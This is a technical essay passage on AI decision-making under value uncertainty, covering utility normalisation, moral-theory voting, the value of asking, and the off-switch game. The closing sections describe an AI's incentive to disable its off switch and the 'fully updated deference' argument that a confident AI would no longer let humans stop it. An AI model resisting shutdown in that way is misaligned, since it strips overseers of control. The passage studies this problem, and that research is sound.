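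Later experiments on five Atari games gave mixed results. In *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, Brown and Niekum (2019) inferred rewards from 12 ranked recordings of mediocre play, using a posterior over the weights of features that a neural network had learned. The policy trained on the MAP reward scored higher than the one trained on the mean reward in four of the five games. In a revised version of the method, *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020), the mean did better in three. In Enduro, the mean scored 450 and MAP 570 in the first paper, but 488 and 135 in the second. The revision changed how the network learned its features and how the weights were scaled, and the ranking of the two estimates evidently depends on such details. Some of the gaps are also small compared with the variation between plays of the same game. In Beam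 Rider, the averages were about 5,500 and 5,870, with standard deviations of around 2,000.

The Atari work also shows what an AI loses by keeping only the most probable (MAP) reward function. In Breakout, the MAP policy's predicted return averaged 98 over the posterior, but 5% of the sampled reward functions put it at −370 or lower. The policy actually played very well, but a designer who had kept only the MAP reward function would have had no sign that it needed checking.

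### Where people's trade-offs belong

A designer who has chosen a loss function still has to decide where to use it. The designer can train the AI on that loss, so that the person's trade-offs shape what it learns, or train it to give accurate probabilities and apply the trade-offs when it decides. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches and found that the second worked better.

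Their leading case is the diagnosis of pneumonia from chest X-rays. Suppose doctors judge a missed case to be 99 times as costly as a false alarm. Engineers often build such a judgement into training by making errors on pneumonia cases count 99 times as much. Autor and colleagues compared this with ordinary training followed by an adjustment to the output. If q is the probability of pneumonia and the only alternative is no pneumonia, the adjusted figure is

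$$\frac{99q}{99q + (1-q)}$$

An X-ray with a 2 per cent chance of showing pneumonia gets a score of about 0.67. The system flags it because that chance is above the 1 per cent threshold.

If the system could learn everything there was to learn from the images, the two approaches would lead to the same decisions. Autor and colleagues explain the difference by separating two things that the training loss affects: how the system classifies an image given what it has learned, and what it learns in the first place. Under the 99-to-1 weighting, a 20 per cent chance of pneumonia should produce an output of 0.96 and a 60 per cent chance an output of 0.99. Learning to tell such cases apart hardly changes the output, so it does little to reduce the weighted loss, and training does little to improve the distinction. (At extreme probabilities the effect can run the other way, and they allow that weighted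 training might do better where the early stages of learning are very easy.)

They ran each comparison five times, on the X-rays and on CIFAR, a standard collection of small labelled photographs. They judged both approaches by the weighted loss, which should favour the system trained on it. For pneumonia, the average loss was 0.805 with weighted training and 0.749 with the later adjustment, about 7 per cent lower. The reduction was 27 per cent when they gave the extra weight to cats in the photographs and 15 per cent for maple trees, but only about 1 per cent for infiltration, another finding on chest X-rays. In every case except infiltration, the worst run with the later adjustment beat the best run with weighted training.

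The gains in the final decisions were smaller. On a measure of how useful the classifications were, the score for pneumonia rose from 0.292 to 0.309, while two of the other X-ray findings showed no average difference. This makes sense because correcting a probability changes a decision only when it moves the probability across the threshold.

Autor and colleagues found that the ordinary system's output, when not adjusted for the trade-offs, did significantly worse on the weighted measures than the system with weighted training. Other researchers had already questioned how much weighting the training loss helps, but Autor and colleagues believe they are the first to show that it can do harm.

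The experiments use labelled images and do not cover tasks with several steps. An AI that learns someone's values rarely has correct labels to learn from, so the size of the effect may not carry over. Still, the files example gives a separate reason to keep the probabilities and the trade-offs apart. The loss from wrongly deleting keepsakes is 44 higher than from archiving them, and the loss from needlessly archiving junk is 6 higher than from deleting it. If the probability of keepsakes is 0.15, weighting it by those differences gives a score of about 0.56, and the assistant rightly archives. But 0.56 is not the probability that the owner treasures the files. If she later asked whether they were worth printing, the assistant would need the original 0.15 and a different set of losses.

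## Can rival accounts of someone's values be put on one scale?

To choose between deletion and archiving, the assistant compares a loss of 44 under one hypothesis with a loss of 6 under the other. This comparison makes sense only if a unit of loss is worth the same under both, and we cannot tell from the owner's choices whether it is.

### What choices leave open

If a utility function u represents someone's choices, including her choices between gambles, then so does au + b, for any positive number a and any number b. The constant b moves the zero point, which has no effect on averaging (though it can matter to rules that look at the worst case). The factor a changes the unit. As with the factor of 1.25 earlier, doubling every utility under the keepsakes hypothesis leaves the owner's preferences as they were but changes the assistant's decision:

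| Action | Utility if junk (0.9) | Doubled utility if keepsakes (0.1) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 10 | −80 | 1 |
| Archive | 4 | 8 | 4.4 |
| Leave | 0 | 12 | 1.2 |

The assistant deletes the files under the original numbers and archives them under these. If a designer multiplies the keepsakes utilities by k, deleting is best when k is below about 1.23, archiving is best when k is between about 1.23 and 18, and leaving the files alone is best when k is above 18. Each of the three actions is therefore the Bayes action for some choice of unit.

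Multiplying one account's utilities by k has the same effect on the decision as multiplying that account's odds by k. For example, doubling the keepsakes utilities is equivalent to raising the odds of keepsakes from 1:9 to 2:9. An arbitrary choice of unit can therefore change which action the AI chooses, however carefully the posterior was estimated.

The exponential model of choice cannot by itself put rival hypotheses about a person's utilities on one scale. In the model, the more a person cares about a difference, the less often she gets it wrong. But the predictions depend only on the rationality coefficient β multiplied by the utilities, so if the designer doubles the utilities under one hypothesis and halves β under it, every predicted choice stays the same. Using one β for all the hypotheses, as in the reminders example, therefore requires an assumption about how their units compare.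 Error-free choices between pairs of options reveal even less. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) point out in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that a robot can learn only the order of the options from such choices, and any increasing transformation of the utilities would fit them equally well.

### Ways to set a common unit

Most proposals rescale each hypothesis separately. They subtract a zero point z and divide by a unit c:

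$$\tilde{u}_\theta(o) = \frac{u_\theta(o) - z_\theta}{c_\theta}$$

The proposals differ in what they use for z and c.

- *Equal range* takes z to be the lowest utility and c to be the highest minus the lowest, so every hypothesis runs from 0 to 1.
- *Equal variance* takes z to be the mean utility of the options, m, and c to be their standard deviation, √((1/n) Σ (u − m)²).
- *A shared reference outcome* requires two outcomes, r₀ and r₁, whose difference matters equally under every hypothesis. Then z is u(r₀) and c is u(r₁) − u(r₀).

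The next table applies the first two to the original utilities, with the probability of keepsakes at 0.15.

| Scale | Delete | Archive | Leave | Deletion is best until the probability of keepsakes reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw utilities | 2.5 | 4 | 0.9 | 0.12 |
| Equal range | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| Equal variance | 0.89 | −0.04 | −0.85 | 0.41 |

The raw utilities favour archiving, but both rescaled versions favour deletion. In the raw numbers, the best and worst actions are 46 apart if the files are keepsakes and only 10 apart if they are junk. Equal range shrinks both gaps to 1. That is an improvement if the gap of 46 was an accident of how someone wrote the function down, but if the owner really has more to lose when the files are keepsakes, the rescaling removes the most important fact in the problem. Making the loss of the keepsakes worse never brings the equal-range threshold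 below 0.375, so the assistant would still delete the files if there were a one-in-three chance that they were irreplaceable.

A reference outcome can preserve differences in stakes, but here it has to come from outside the decision, because the two hypotheses rank the three actions in opposite orders. One candidate might be the loss of an hour of the owner's time. If that lowers her utility by 5 units under both hypotheses, the raw utilities stand, and the assistant archives when the keepsakes hypothesis has probability 0.15. If it lowers her utility by 5 units under the junk hypothesis and 10 under the keepsakes hypothesis, the keepsakes units are half as large. Halving the keepsakes utilities gives deletion an expected utility of 5.5 and archiving 3.7, so the assistant deletes. A forum post, *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, applies the same idea to policies, dividing a utility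 function by the difference in expected utility between two of them. Boutilier's suggestion of thinking in terms of money is another version of this approach.

All this assumes that the reference matters equally under each hypothesis. That is plausible for the owner's time, which has little to do with her feelings about old photographs. It would be much less plausible if the hypotheses disagreed about nearly everything.

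Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, mention another method, asking people what an agent should do in various uncertain cases and inferring the scale from their answers. Suppose the owner tells the assistant that it may delete a folder whenever the chance that she treasures it is below 5 per cent. At 5 per cent, deleting and archiving should be equally good, so 0.95 × 6 = 0.05 × 44 × k. This gives k ≈ 2.6, the exchange rate that her ordinary choices did not reveal.

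### The argument over moral theories

Philosophers have worked on a harder version of the problem, in which the hypotheses are moral theories. They call the strength of the reasons for an option, according to one theory, its *choice-worthiness*. The most widely suggested rule is to maximise its expected value,

$$EC(a) = \sum_i C_i\, W_i(a)$$

where C_i is the decision-maker's degree of belief in theory i, and W_i(a) is how choice-worthy that theory makes option a. It is the expected-loss rule in another vocabulary.

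MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, illustrate how hard it is to compare units across theories with a policy that would halve average wellbeing and quadruple the population. Adopting the policy is wrong under average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by average wellbeing, but rejecting it is wrong under total utilitarianism, which ranks them by the sum. Neither theory determines which wrong is greater. Several philosophers conclude that such comparisons are never or almost never possible, and therefore reject expected choice-worthiness.

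The usual argument for maximizing expected value is that stakes should count. Gustafsson (2022) gives an example with two options in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*. The first is worth 5 according to theory T1 and 1 according to T2, while the second is worth 4 according to both. Someone who believes T1 with probability 0.55 and follows the more probable theory takes the first option, even though its expected value is 3.2 and the second's is 4. But saying that more is at stake under T2 assumes that the two theories share a unit, which the critics deny.

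Gustafsson also has an argument that needs no shared unit. Following the most probable theory, a policy known as My Favourite Theory, is the counterpart of acting on the MAP estimate. Imagine that someone gives T1 and T2 equal probability but knows that a new argument will soon raise one of them to 0.6. If it favours T1, she will face the choice just described. If it favours T2, she will face the mirror image, where the first option is worth 1 according to T1 and 5 according to T2. My Favourite Theory recommends the first option each time. If T1 is true, the chance that the argument will favour it is 0.6, so her plan is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 by T1's own measure. Always taking the second option is worth 4. The same figures hold for T2. She has knowingly followed a plan that is worse according to every theory she thinks might be true. (Here the choice she faces depends on which theory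 the argument supports. Gustafsson gives a more complex case that drops this feature.)

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord want to keep the averaging and supply the missing units. Ted Lockhart had proposed giving every moral theory the same range, but Andrew Sepielli replied that this seemed arbitrary, since one could instead equalise the mean and the maximum. Amartya Sen had objected similarly in 1970 to using equal range to compare different people's utilities, because one could as fairly give 0 to the worst option and 1 to the sum of all the utilities. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore start from the principle that each theory should have "equal say", and look for scales that follow from two precise versions of it. The first version can yield equal variance, equal range, or a scale based on the average distance from the median option, depending on which further assumptions they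 add. The second can yield equal variance or a scale based on the average distance between pairs of options. They tentatively recommend equal variance, the only scale that both versions can yield.

They also argue for fixing the scale once, across all the decisions a person might face, because scaling separately within each decision produces cycles. Suppose three equally probable hypotheses rank three options A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. When only two options are available, each hypothesis assigns 1 to the option it ranks higher and 0 to the other, so the option that more hypotheses rank higher wins. A then beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. A single scale for all decisions avoids this and lets the stakes vary between decisions, but it requires probabilities for the decisions that might come up, and these would be very hard to estimate for a general-purpose AI.

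Giving theories equal say makes sense as a compromise when they have no common measure. When they can be meaningfully compared, it discards information, as the files example shows. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, therefore treat variance voting as a method for theories that cannot be compared. Gustafsson argues that his objection extends to variance normalisation. This is easy to check when theories are scaled separately within each decision, because with two options the more probable theory always determines the choice, as it does under My Favourite Theory. But a scale fixed across both choices in his first example would give the two theories the same unit and recommend the better plan, so that example does not count against the version that MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord prefer. A collaborator on the search for a principled scale is less optimistic, and writes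 in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that "in a certain sense, this work failed".

### Voting by moral theories

Ecoffet and Lehman applied these ideas to reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Their test cases are grid-world versions of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will hit X people unless the agent steps on a switch that diverts it towards one bystander. The utilitarian score counts everyone harmed, so it is −1 for switching and −X for doing nothing. The deontological score is based on rules for how to act and counts only harm the agent causes, so it is −1 for switching and 0 for doing nothing.

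Ecoffet and Lehman show that multiplying the deontological scores by ten can change the agent's choice without changing the deontological ranking. If X is 5 and each theory has a probability of 0.5, the expected choice-worthiness of switching is −1 and that of doing nothing is −2.5, so the agent switches. After the rescaling, switching is worth −5.5 and doing nothing is still worth −2.5, so the agent does nothing.

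Their first alternative is *Nash voting*. A separate learning program represents each theory and tries to maximize the total score under that theory. Every program starts an episode with the same voting budget. At each step, it casts votes of any size for or against each action, which use up its budget. The agent multiplies each program's votes by the probability of its theory, adds up the results for each action, and takes the action with the highest total. The programs train against each other, with the aim of reaching a Nash equilibrium, where no program could do better by changing only its own strategy.

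With a single trolley, each program has no later decision to save votes for, so it uses its whole budget on the action it prefers, and the more probable theory decides the outcome whether X is 2 or 10. When an episode contained two trolleys and one budget, and the programs did not know the second X in advance, they saved votes if the first trolley threatened few people, so the outcome began to depend on the stakes.

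Nash voting also has trouble with compromise. In another dilemma, the agent can push a large man onto the track, divert the trolley towards two people, or do nothing:

| | Push | Divert towards two | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian score | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontological score | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Diverting the trolley is a decent second best on both counts. Apart from minor artefacts, Nash voting chose it only when the programs had trained without knowing which theory they were up against, and then only occasionally. This suggests that tactical voting was part of the reason it was chosen so rarely.

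*Variance voting* removes the tactics by computing the votes directly. For each theory the agent learns a Q-value, the expected future score after each action, and then chooses

$$a^*(s) = \arg\max_a \sum_i C_i\, v_i(s,a), \qquad v_i(s,a) = \frac{Q_i(s,a) - m_i(s)}{\sigma_i}$$

Here v_i(s, a) is theory i's vote for action a in situation s, m_i(s) is the theory's mean Q-value over the available actions, and σ_i² is the variance of its Q-values averaged over the situations the agent meets. A theory that never prefers one action to another has no effect on the vote. This method extends equal variance to a series of decisions. The tenfold rescaling did not affect it, and it responded to X even with one trolley. When the theories had similar probabilities, the agent using it diverted the trolley towards the two people.

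Each Q-value has to be calculated as if the agent will keep following the compromise. In one test, the agent had to lie to a guard before it could push the man. Ordinary Q-learning calculated the utilitarian Q-values as if the push would follow the lie. The agent therefore often lied, but the push was then voted down, which is bad by both theories. Learning from the actions the agent actually took next removed the problem, apart from rare lapses in training.

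Ecoffet and Lehman exposed the weakness of variance voting by adding a "doomsday" action, with a utilitarian score of −300 and a deontological score of −10. Neither theory would ever favour this action and the agent never took it, but adding it changed many decisions from switching to doing nothing. It increased the utilitarian variance far more than the deontological variance, which shrank the utilitarian votes on every other action. In a one-step calculation with equal probabilities and X spread evenly from 1 to 10, variance voting switches once X passes about 6.2. With the doomsday action included, X would have to pass 32.

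Some flaw of this kind is unavoidable. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem implies that no deterministic voting method without a dictator can guarantee both *Pareto efficiency* (it never chooses an option when every voter ranks another above it) and *independence of irrelevant alternatives* (adding an option never makes a previously rejected one win). Expected choice-worthiness avoids this problem only by assuming that the rival accounts share a common unit.

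| Method | Unaffected by rescaling one theory | Responds to stakes | Can compromise | Pareto efficient | Independent of irrelevant alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected choice-worthiness | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nash voting | Yes | Only over several decisions | Rarely | Probably not | Probably |
| Variance voting | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Ecoffet and Lehman conjecture the two "probably" entries but do not prove them. Their experiments are illustrations more than measurements. Ecoffet and Lehman trained each variant once, and when training did not stabilize, mostly with Nash voting, they picked the plot that looked most representative. They also wrote the scores by hand, as a few numbers, and nobody yet knows how to write a deontological score for a realistic task.

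### A parliament of hypotheses

Nick Bostrom suggested in 2009 that a morally uncertain person could imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain before they vote instead of averaging their views, so those who care little about one issue can give way on it in return for support on another.

Bargaining theory shows how this could work without a common unit. One standard solution, due to John Nash, picks the option with the highest weighted product of gains over a fallback, the result if talks break down:

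$$a^* = \arg\max_a \prod_\theta \big(u_\theta(a) - d_\theta\big)^{p(\theta \mid D)}$$

The fallback has utility d_θ under hypothesis θ, and the formula considers only options with utility of at least d_θ under every hypothesis. Doubling all the utilities under the keepsakes hypothesis, including the fallback's, multiplies the product by the same factor for every action, so the choice stays the same.

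The outcome now depends on the fallback, which is what the assistant does if talks fail. If it leaves the files where they are, the keepsakes delegates can do no better and will refuse every offer. If it deletes the files, the junk delegates will refuse. If each side expects its own worst result, archiving is the only one of the three actions that makes both sides better off. Changing the fallback can produce any of the three actions, as changing the unit did, and it can do so whatever the probabilities are. A real parliament would have other issues to trade over, which would weaken the fallback's effect but make the outcome harder to predict.

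In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley objects that a parliament still contains a version of the exchange-rate problem. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* supports him, since it classes Nash's solution as a way of normalising utilities that sets each hypothesis's scale according to all the others. It adds that a normalisation that is Pareto efficient and has no dictator cannot be independent of irrelevant alternatives or immune to lying. Lying may matter less for an AI, which can compute what each hypothesis implies without asking a delegate.

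### Giving up the single scale

Eckersley proposes that an AI use a *partial order*, in which one outcome can be better than another, worse, equal, or unranked. Unranked is different from equal. A small improvement to one of two equal outcomes makes it better, but someone torn between outcomes that serve different ends may be just as torn after a small improvement to one of them. Designers of systems that learn from human feedback usually take "I can't say" to mean ignorance or indifference, but Eckersley thinks it sometimes means neither.

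Eckersley bases his case on results from population ethics, which compares possible populations. Philosophers have found sets of attractive principles that together rank populations in a circle. One principle ranks the second population at least as high as the first, another ranks the third at least as high as the second, and so on, until a final principle ranks the first above the last. No complete ranking can satisfy them all. A partial order can avoid contradicting any of them, but it must leave at least two of the comparisons unranked. If only one were unranked, the others would together imply a ranking for it.

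A probability distribution over complete rankings has a similar limit. Every complete ranking breaks at least one principle in the circle, so the probabilities of breaking each one must add up to at least 1. In a circle of three principles, at least one has a probability of a third or more of being broken. Eckersley concludes from this that designers should avoid complete rankings in high-stakes systems. The theorems support only the weaker claim that any complete ranking must give up a principle many people find compelling. Some philosophers are willing to give one up, and some systems, such as one that sorts files, will never encounter these cases.

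In Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon's model, a single person has several utility functions at once and may select more than one option when none is better on all of them. In their example, an option with utilities of 9.47 and 3.05 beats one with 7.25 and 1.79 because it is higher on both measures. Compared with an option with 9.1 and 8.88, it is higher on the first measure and lower on the second, so the person keeps both options. From 100 such choices, a statistical model recovered both utility functions, up to transformations that would have led to the same choices.

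When a person with two utility functions has to pick one option, Benavoli and colleagues suppose that she weighs the functions slightly differently each time. She may then choose one option today and the other tomorrow. A system that assumes a single utility function will treat this inconsistency as error, and the apparent errors will be largest where her values conflict most. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that standard methods for aligning language models, which make people choose one of two answers, are flawed from the start, and they show that this mistake affects when an AI should defer. The shifting weights are an assumption, and Benavoli and colleagues give no data from real annotators. However, a system can't test that assumption directly unless it offers "I can't decide" as an answer.

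Benavoli and colleagues also propose giving some values absolute priority over others. A *lexicographic* utility is a list, (ν₁, ν₂), that ranks options by ν₁ and uses ν₂ only to break ties, much as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and uses the second to break ties. They apply this to an AI that should obey an instruction to shut down. With an ordinary utility function, the designer could add a bonus for obeying, but the bonus would have to exceed everything the AI could gain from carrying on, and that total grows with the number of tasks. An infinite bonus would make the differences between the tasks irrelevant. Putting obedience first in the list and the tasks second avoids both problems.

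The method suits an instruction with a clear meaning and predictable results. Benavoli and colleagues recognise that it fits most other values badly. If "do not kill" comes first, a robot may refuse to drive, because every journey carries some risk of a fatal accident. Similarly, an assistant that gave absolute priority to protecting keepsakes could never delete anything, because no file is certain to be junk.

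### When no option is ranked best

Suppose the owner wants a tidy disk and is also attached to her old files, so both columns of the original table describe her. No action beats another on both counts, so all three remain. Benavoli and colleagues also consider a stricter rule that keeps only the options that are best on at least one count. It drops archiving, which is probably the option she would want, and retains only deletion and leaving the files alone.

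In their model, the robot stays undecided in such cases and takes no action. But for the assistant, taking no action means leaving the files in place, which is one of the three options and gives no weight to the untidy disk. Eckersley lists other possibilities and says none is ideal: the AI can ask a person, choose at random, look harder for a clearly better option, treat the unranked options as equal, or do research that might break the tie.

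Looking harder is the most attractive of these when it works. If the owner has an online album, moving the files there might clear the disk and keep the photographs safe, which would be better than any of the three original actions.

Choosing at random is dangerous if the AI does it often. Ecoffet and Lehman consider an agent that draws a theory at random, in proportion to its probability, and does what that theory recommends. If a theory with a probability of 0.1 per cent recommends a catastrophic action, an agent that draws afresh for each of 1,000 decisions has about a 63 per cent chance of taking that action at least once. Choosing evenly among all the options that no other option beats could be worse, because one very improbable hypothesis can keep a terrible option among them.

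Eckersley suggests that an AI with probabilities over complete rankings could take the option most likely to be best if that option leads the runner-up by a set margin, and otherwise ask for supervision. With the probability of keepsakes at 0.15, deletion leads by 0.85 to 0.15, so the assistant would probably delete without asking. The rule doesn't need to compare units because it ignores the stakes, as the 0–1 loss does.

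Treating unranked options as equal can leave the owner worse off than when she started. Suppose leaving the files alone scores 0 for tidiness and 6 for attachment, while archiving them scores 4 on both. Neither option is better on both scores, so they are unranked and the assistant may archive. Restoring the files later, with their original dates lost, might score 0 and 5. This is also unranked against archiving, so the assistant may do it, and the owner ends up with an untidy disk and damaged files. Eckersley notes that an AI working from piecemeal comparisons may need to keep records to avoid cycling between options. Here, a record that the files were once untouched in their folder would be enough to rule out the restoration.

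## When should the AI ask or defer instead of acting?

Asking a person what she wants takes up her time. An AI that minimises expected loss can weigh that time against the benefit of asking, because it can work out beforehand how much an answer would reduce its loss on average.

### What an answer is worth

In the files example, learning which value hypothesis is true before acting would be worth 4.6, the same as the lowest expected regret. The two are always equal. If VPI stands for this *value of perfect information*, then

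$$\text{VPI} = \sum_\theta p(\theta \mid D)\max_{a'} U_\theta(a') - \max_a \sum_\theta p(\theta \mid D)\,U_\theta(a) = \min_a \sum_\theta p(\theta \mid D)\Big[\max_{a'} U_\theta(a') - U_\theta(a)\Big]$$

The second step holds because subtracting the largest average leaves the smallest difference. The assistant should therefore ask if the loss from asking is less than 4.6 units. If an hour of the owner's time is worth 5 units, the assistant could take up to 55 minutes. One question about one folder is easily worth asking, but asking about every folder may not be, since a disk may hold thousands.

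Answers are rarely perfect, but a free one never lowers the AI's expected utility by its own reckoning. If y stands for the answer, then

$$\sum_y p(y)\max_a EU(a \mid y) \;\ge\; \max_a \sum_y p(y)\,EU(a \mid y) = \max_a EU(a)$$

If the AI asks first, it can pick the best action for each answer. If it acts without asking, it has to pick one action for all of them, which it could also do after asking by ignoring the answer. Asking improves its choice only if some answer would change the action.

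Information is most valuable when the choice between actions is close, which may not be when the AI is least sure what someone wants. If q is the probability that the files are keepsakes, perfect information is worth 46q as long as deletion is the best choice. Its value peaks at 5.52 when q is 0.12, the point where archiving becomes as good as deleting. At even odds it is worth only 4, because archiving is tolerable whether or not the files are keepsakes.

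Asking can be worthwhile under one posterior and not under another, even if both give the same average utilities. In the earlier variant with a 0.01 chance that the files are the last photographs of someone who has died, deletion is again worth 5 on average, but perfect information is worth 5.5. Perfect information is worth nothing to an assistant that is certain the utilities equal those averages. If asking reduced utility by 5, only the assistant that might be deleting the photographs would ask.

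### When the answer may be wrong

Now suppose the owner answers wrongly with probability e, whichever hypothesis is true. An assistant that simply obeys will delete the files if she calls them junk and leave them if she calls them keepsakes. Its expected utility is

$$0.9\,[10(1-e) + 0\cdot e] + 0.1\,[6(1-e) - 40e] = 9.6 - 13.6e$$

This beats acting alone, which is worth 5, only if e is below about 0.34. The assistant does better if it treats her answer as evidence, updates its beliefs and picks the action with the highest expected value.

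| Chance of a wrong answer | Obey the answer | Treat the answer as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 0.1 | 8.24 | 8.42 |
| 0.2 | 6.88 | 7.44 |
| 0.4 | 4.16 | 5.48 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 5 |

At an error rate of 0.2, an answer of "junk" lowers the probability of keepsakes to about 0.03, and the assistant deletes the files. An answer of "keepsakes" raises it only to about 0.31, and the assistant archives them. This isn't what she asked for, but it avoids the −40 and still tidies the disk somewhat. At an error rate of 0.4, obeying her answer is worse than never asking, though treating it as evidence is still worth 0.48. By about 0.45, the assistant has no reason to ask because neither answer would change what it does.

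The advantage of interpreting an answer depends on the assistant knowing how reliable the answer is. If the owner never errs but the assistant thinks she errs 20 per cent of the time, it archives keepsakes that it should leave, and its true expected utility is 9.4 instead of 9.6. If it thinks she is wrong half the time, it ignores her answer, and its true expected utility is 5.

### The off-switch game

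Hadfield-Menell and colleagues applied this reasoning to an AI that a person can turn off. They were responding to a worry that Russell illustrates with a robot sent to fetch coffee. The robot can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off, so it has a reason to disable its off switch even if nobody gave it the goal of surviving.

Their off-switch game has two players, a robot and a human, who receive the same payoff. The robot is considering one action, which is worth U to the human. She knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options:

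- It can act at once, which bypasses the human and pays U.
- It can switch itself off, which pays 0.
- It can announce the action and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead, for a payoff of U, or switches it off, for a payoff of 0.

Theorem 1 supposes that the human is rational, in the sense that she lets the robot act when U is at least 0 and switches it off otherwise. Waiting is then never worse than the robot's other options. It is strictly better if the robot gives some probability to U being positive and some to its being negative. The proof compares waiting with each alternative. Waiting avoids the losses the robot would cause by acting at once, and it secures the gains the robot would miss by switching itself off. The advantage of waiting over the better alternative is the smaller of these two amounts:

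$$\Delta = \min\big\{P(U>0)\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0],\;\; P(U<0)\,\mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\big\}$$

Suppose the assistant proposes deleting the files, and they stay where they are if she switches the assistant off. Compared with leaving them, deletion is worth 10 if they are junk and −46 if they are keepsakes. Acting at once has an expected value of 4.4 and waiting for her decision has an expected value of 9, so Δ is 4.6. This is again the value of perfect information, because the assistant learns from her decision whether the files are junk.

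The result depends on the human's choice being related to U. If the action were instead stopped by something like a lightning strike, which was as likely to stop a good action as a bad one, waiting would be worth some fraction of the action's expected value, so it could never be better than both acting and switching off.

A corollary covers the case where the robot is certain of U. Suppose U is 10 and the human lets the robot act with probability π. Acting is worth 10 and waiting is worth 10π, so waiting is optimal only if she is certain to make the right choice, in which case the two options are equally good.

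### A human who makes mistakes

People sometimes press the wrong button. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child a big red off switch. They model a fallible human with the exponential formula, so the probability that she lets the robot act is

$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta U}}$$

where β is again the rationality coefficient. Because the formula makes costly errors rarer, it favours deferring more than a fixed error rate does. With β at 0.1, the owner wrongly stops the assistant from deleting junk about 27 per cent of the time, but she wrongly lets it delete keepsakes only 1 per cent of the time. Waiting is then worth 6.5, still well above 4.4. The assistant stops waiting only when β falls below about 0.033.

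If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,P(\text{correction})$$

Here π′(U) is the rate at which the human becomes more likely to permit an action as it gets better. A correction is any case where she overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if corrections were random. Deferring therefore makes sense when the robot is unsure and her choices track the action's value, and less when the robot has a strong opinion.

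Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied the robot's uncertainty in a version of the game where it first receives a noisy signal of what the human wants. The average payoff was highest when the robot's uncertainty matched the true posterior. Adding more uncertainty strengthened the robot's incentive to wait but made it less useful, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

Theorem 1 also assumes that the robot's payoff is the human's utility, that its beliefs about her are sound, and that she knows everything relevant to U. There is only one round, waiting carries no penalty, and the robot can't influence her decision except by disabling the switch. Her decision is also its only source of further information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Freedman and Gleave showing that the main results hold only if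 getting feedback doesn't lower the payoff. A small penalty won't outweigh an advantage of 4.6, but it will make a robot that is already certain, and would otherwise be indifferent, prefer not to defer.

### Why a point estimate never defers

In the off-switch game, the robot starts with a belief about the human's utility function. Benavoli and colleagues had the robot learn this belief by recasting the problem as a *signalling game*, in which one player has private information and sends a message to the other. The human's message is a set of choices between pairs of options, which the robot uses to form a posterior over her utility function. The robot then considers replacing the status quo with a new option. It can make the change immediately, do nothing, or defer and let her choose. The human is *boundedly rational* because random noise affects her perception of each option, so she may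 pick the worse of two options when they are close in utility.

Let m and v be the posterior mean and variance of the new option's advantage over the status quo, and let σ be the standard deviation of the noise on each option. Their formula for the expected gain from deferring then reduces to

$$m\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{s}\right) + \frac{v}{s}\,\phi\!\left(\frac{m}{s}\right), \qquad s=\sqrt{v+2\sigma^2}$$

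where Φ and φ are the cumulative probability and the density of the standard normal distribution. Making the change at once is worth m, and doing nothing is worth 0. If v is zero, the second term vanishes and deferring is worth only a fraction of m. A robot that thinks the new option is better will then make the change without asking.

A robot therefore needs explicit uncertainty to defer to a boundedly rational human, but uncertainty alone isn't enough. Suppose m and σ are both 1, so acting alone is worth 1. When the variance v is 1, deferring is worth about 0.91, so the robot acts alone. When v is 4, deferring is worth about 1.26, so the robot lets the human choose. It starts to defer once v exceeds about 1.65.

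Benavoli and colleagues tested this in 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy preferences. A robot that kept only the MAP estimate never deferred. Three robots that kept some measure of uncertainty deferred in some cases and differed little from one another, although two used fairly rough approximations of the posterior. The MAP robot's result was expected, since the proof rules out deferring when v is zero. But it matters in practice because a standard neural network trained to predict someone's preferences usually gives a point estimate, and so calculates that asking is worth nothing, however little evidence it has.

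Benavoli and colleagues also added a cost for each message. With this cost, a robot that has no uncertainty never defers, even to a perfectly rational human. They advise a person who wants to stay in charge not to penalise the AI for contacting her.

### Fully updated deference

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, the robot's incentive to wait, Δ, shrinks to zero as the robot learns and its uncertainty disappears. A less uncertain robot also tolerates fewer human mistakes before it stops deferring. The table gives the example of an assistant choosing between deleting the files and waiting for the owner's permission.

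| Probability of keepsakes | Gain from waiting if the owner never errs | Highest error rate at which waiting still pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.6 | 34% |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 4.4% |
| 0.001 | 0.046 | 0.46% |

Critics on Arbital, a website of essays about AI alignment, turned this into a general objection called *fully updated deference*. The robot defers because it expects to learn something from the human. Once it has taken account of everything she could tell it, it has no reason left to let her stop it, even if she objects.

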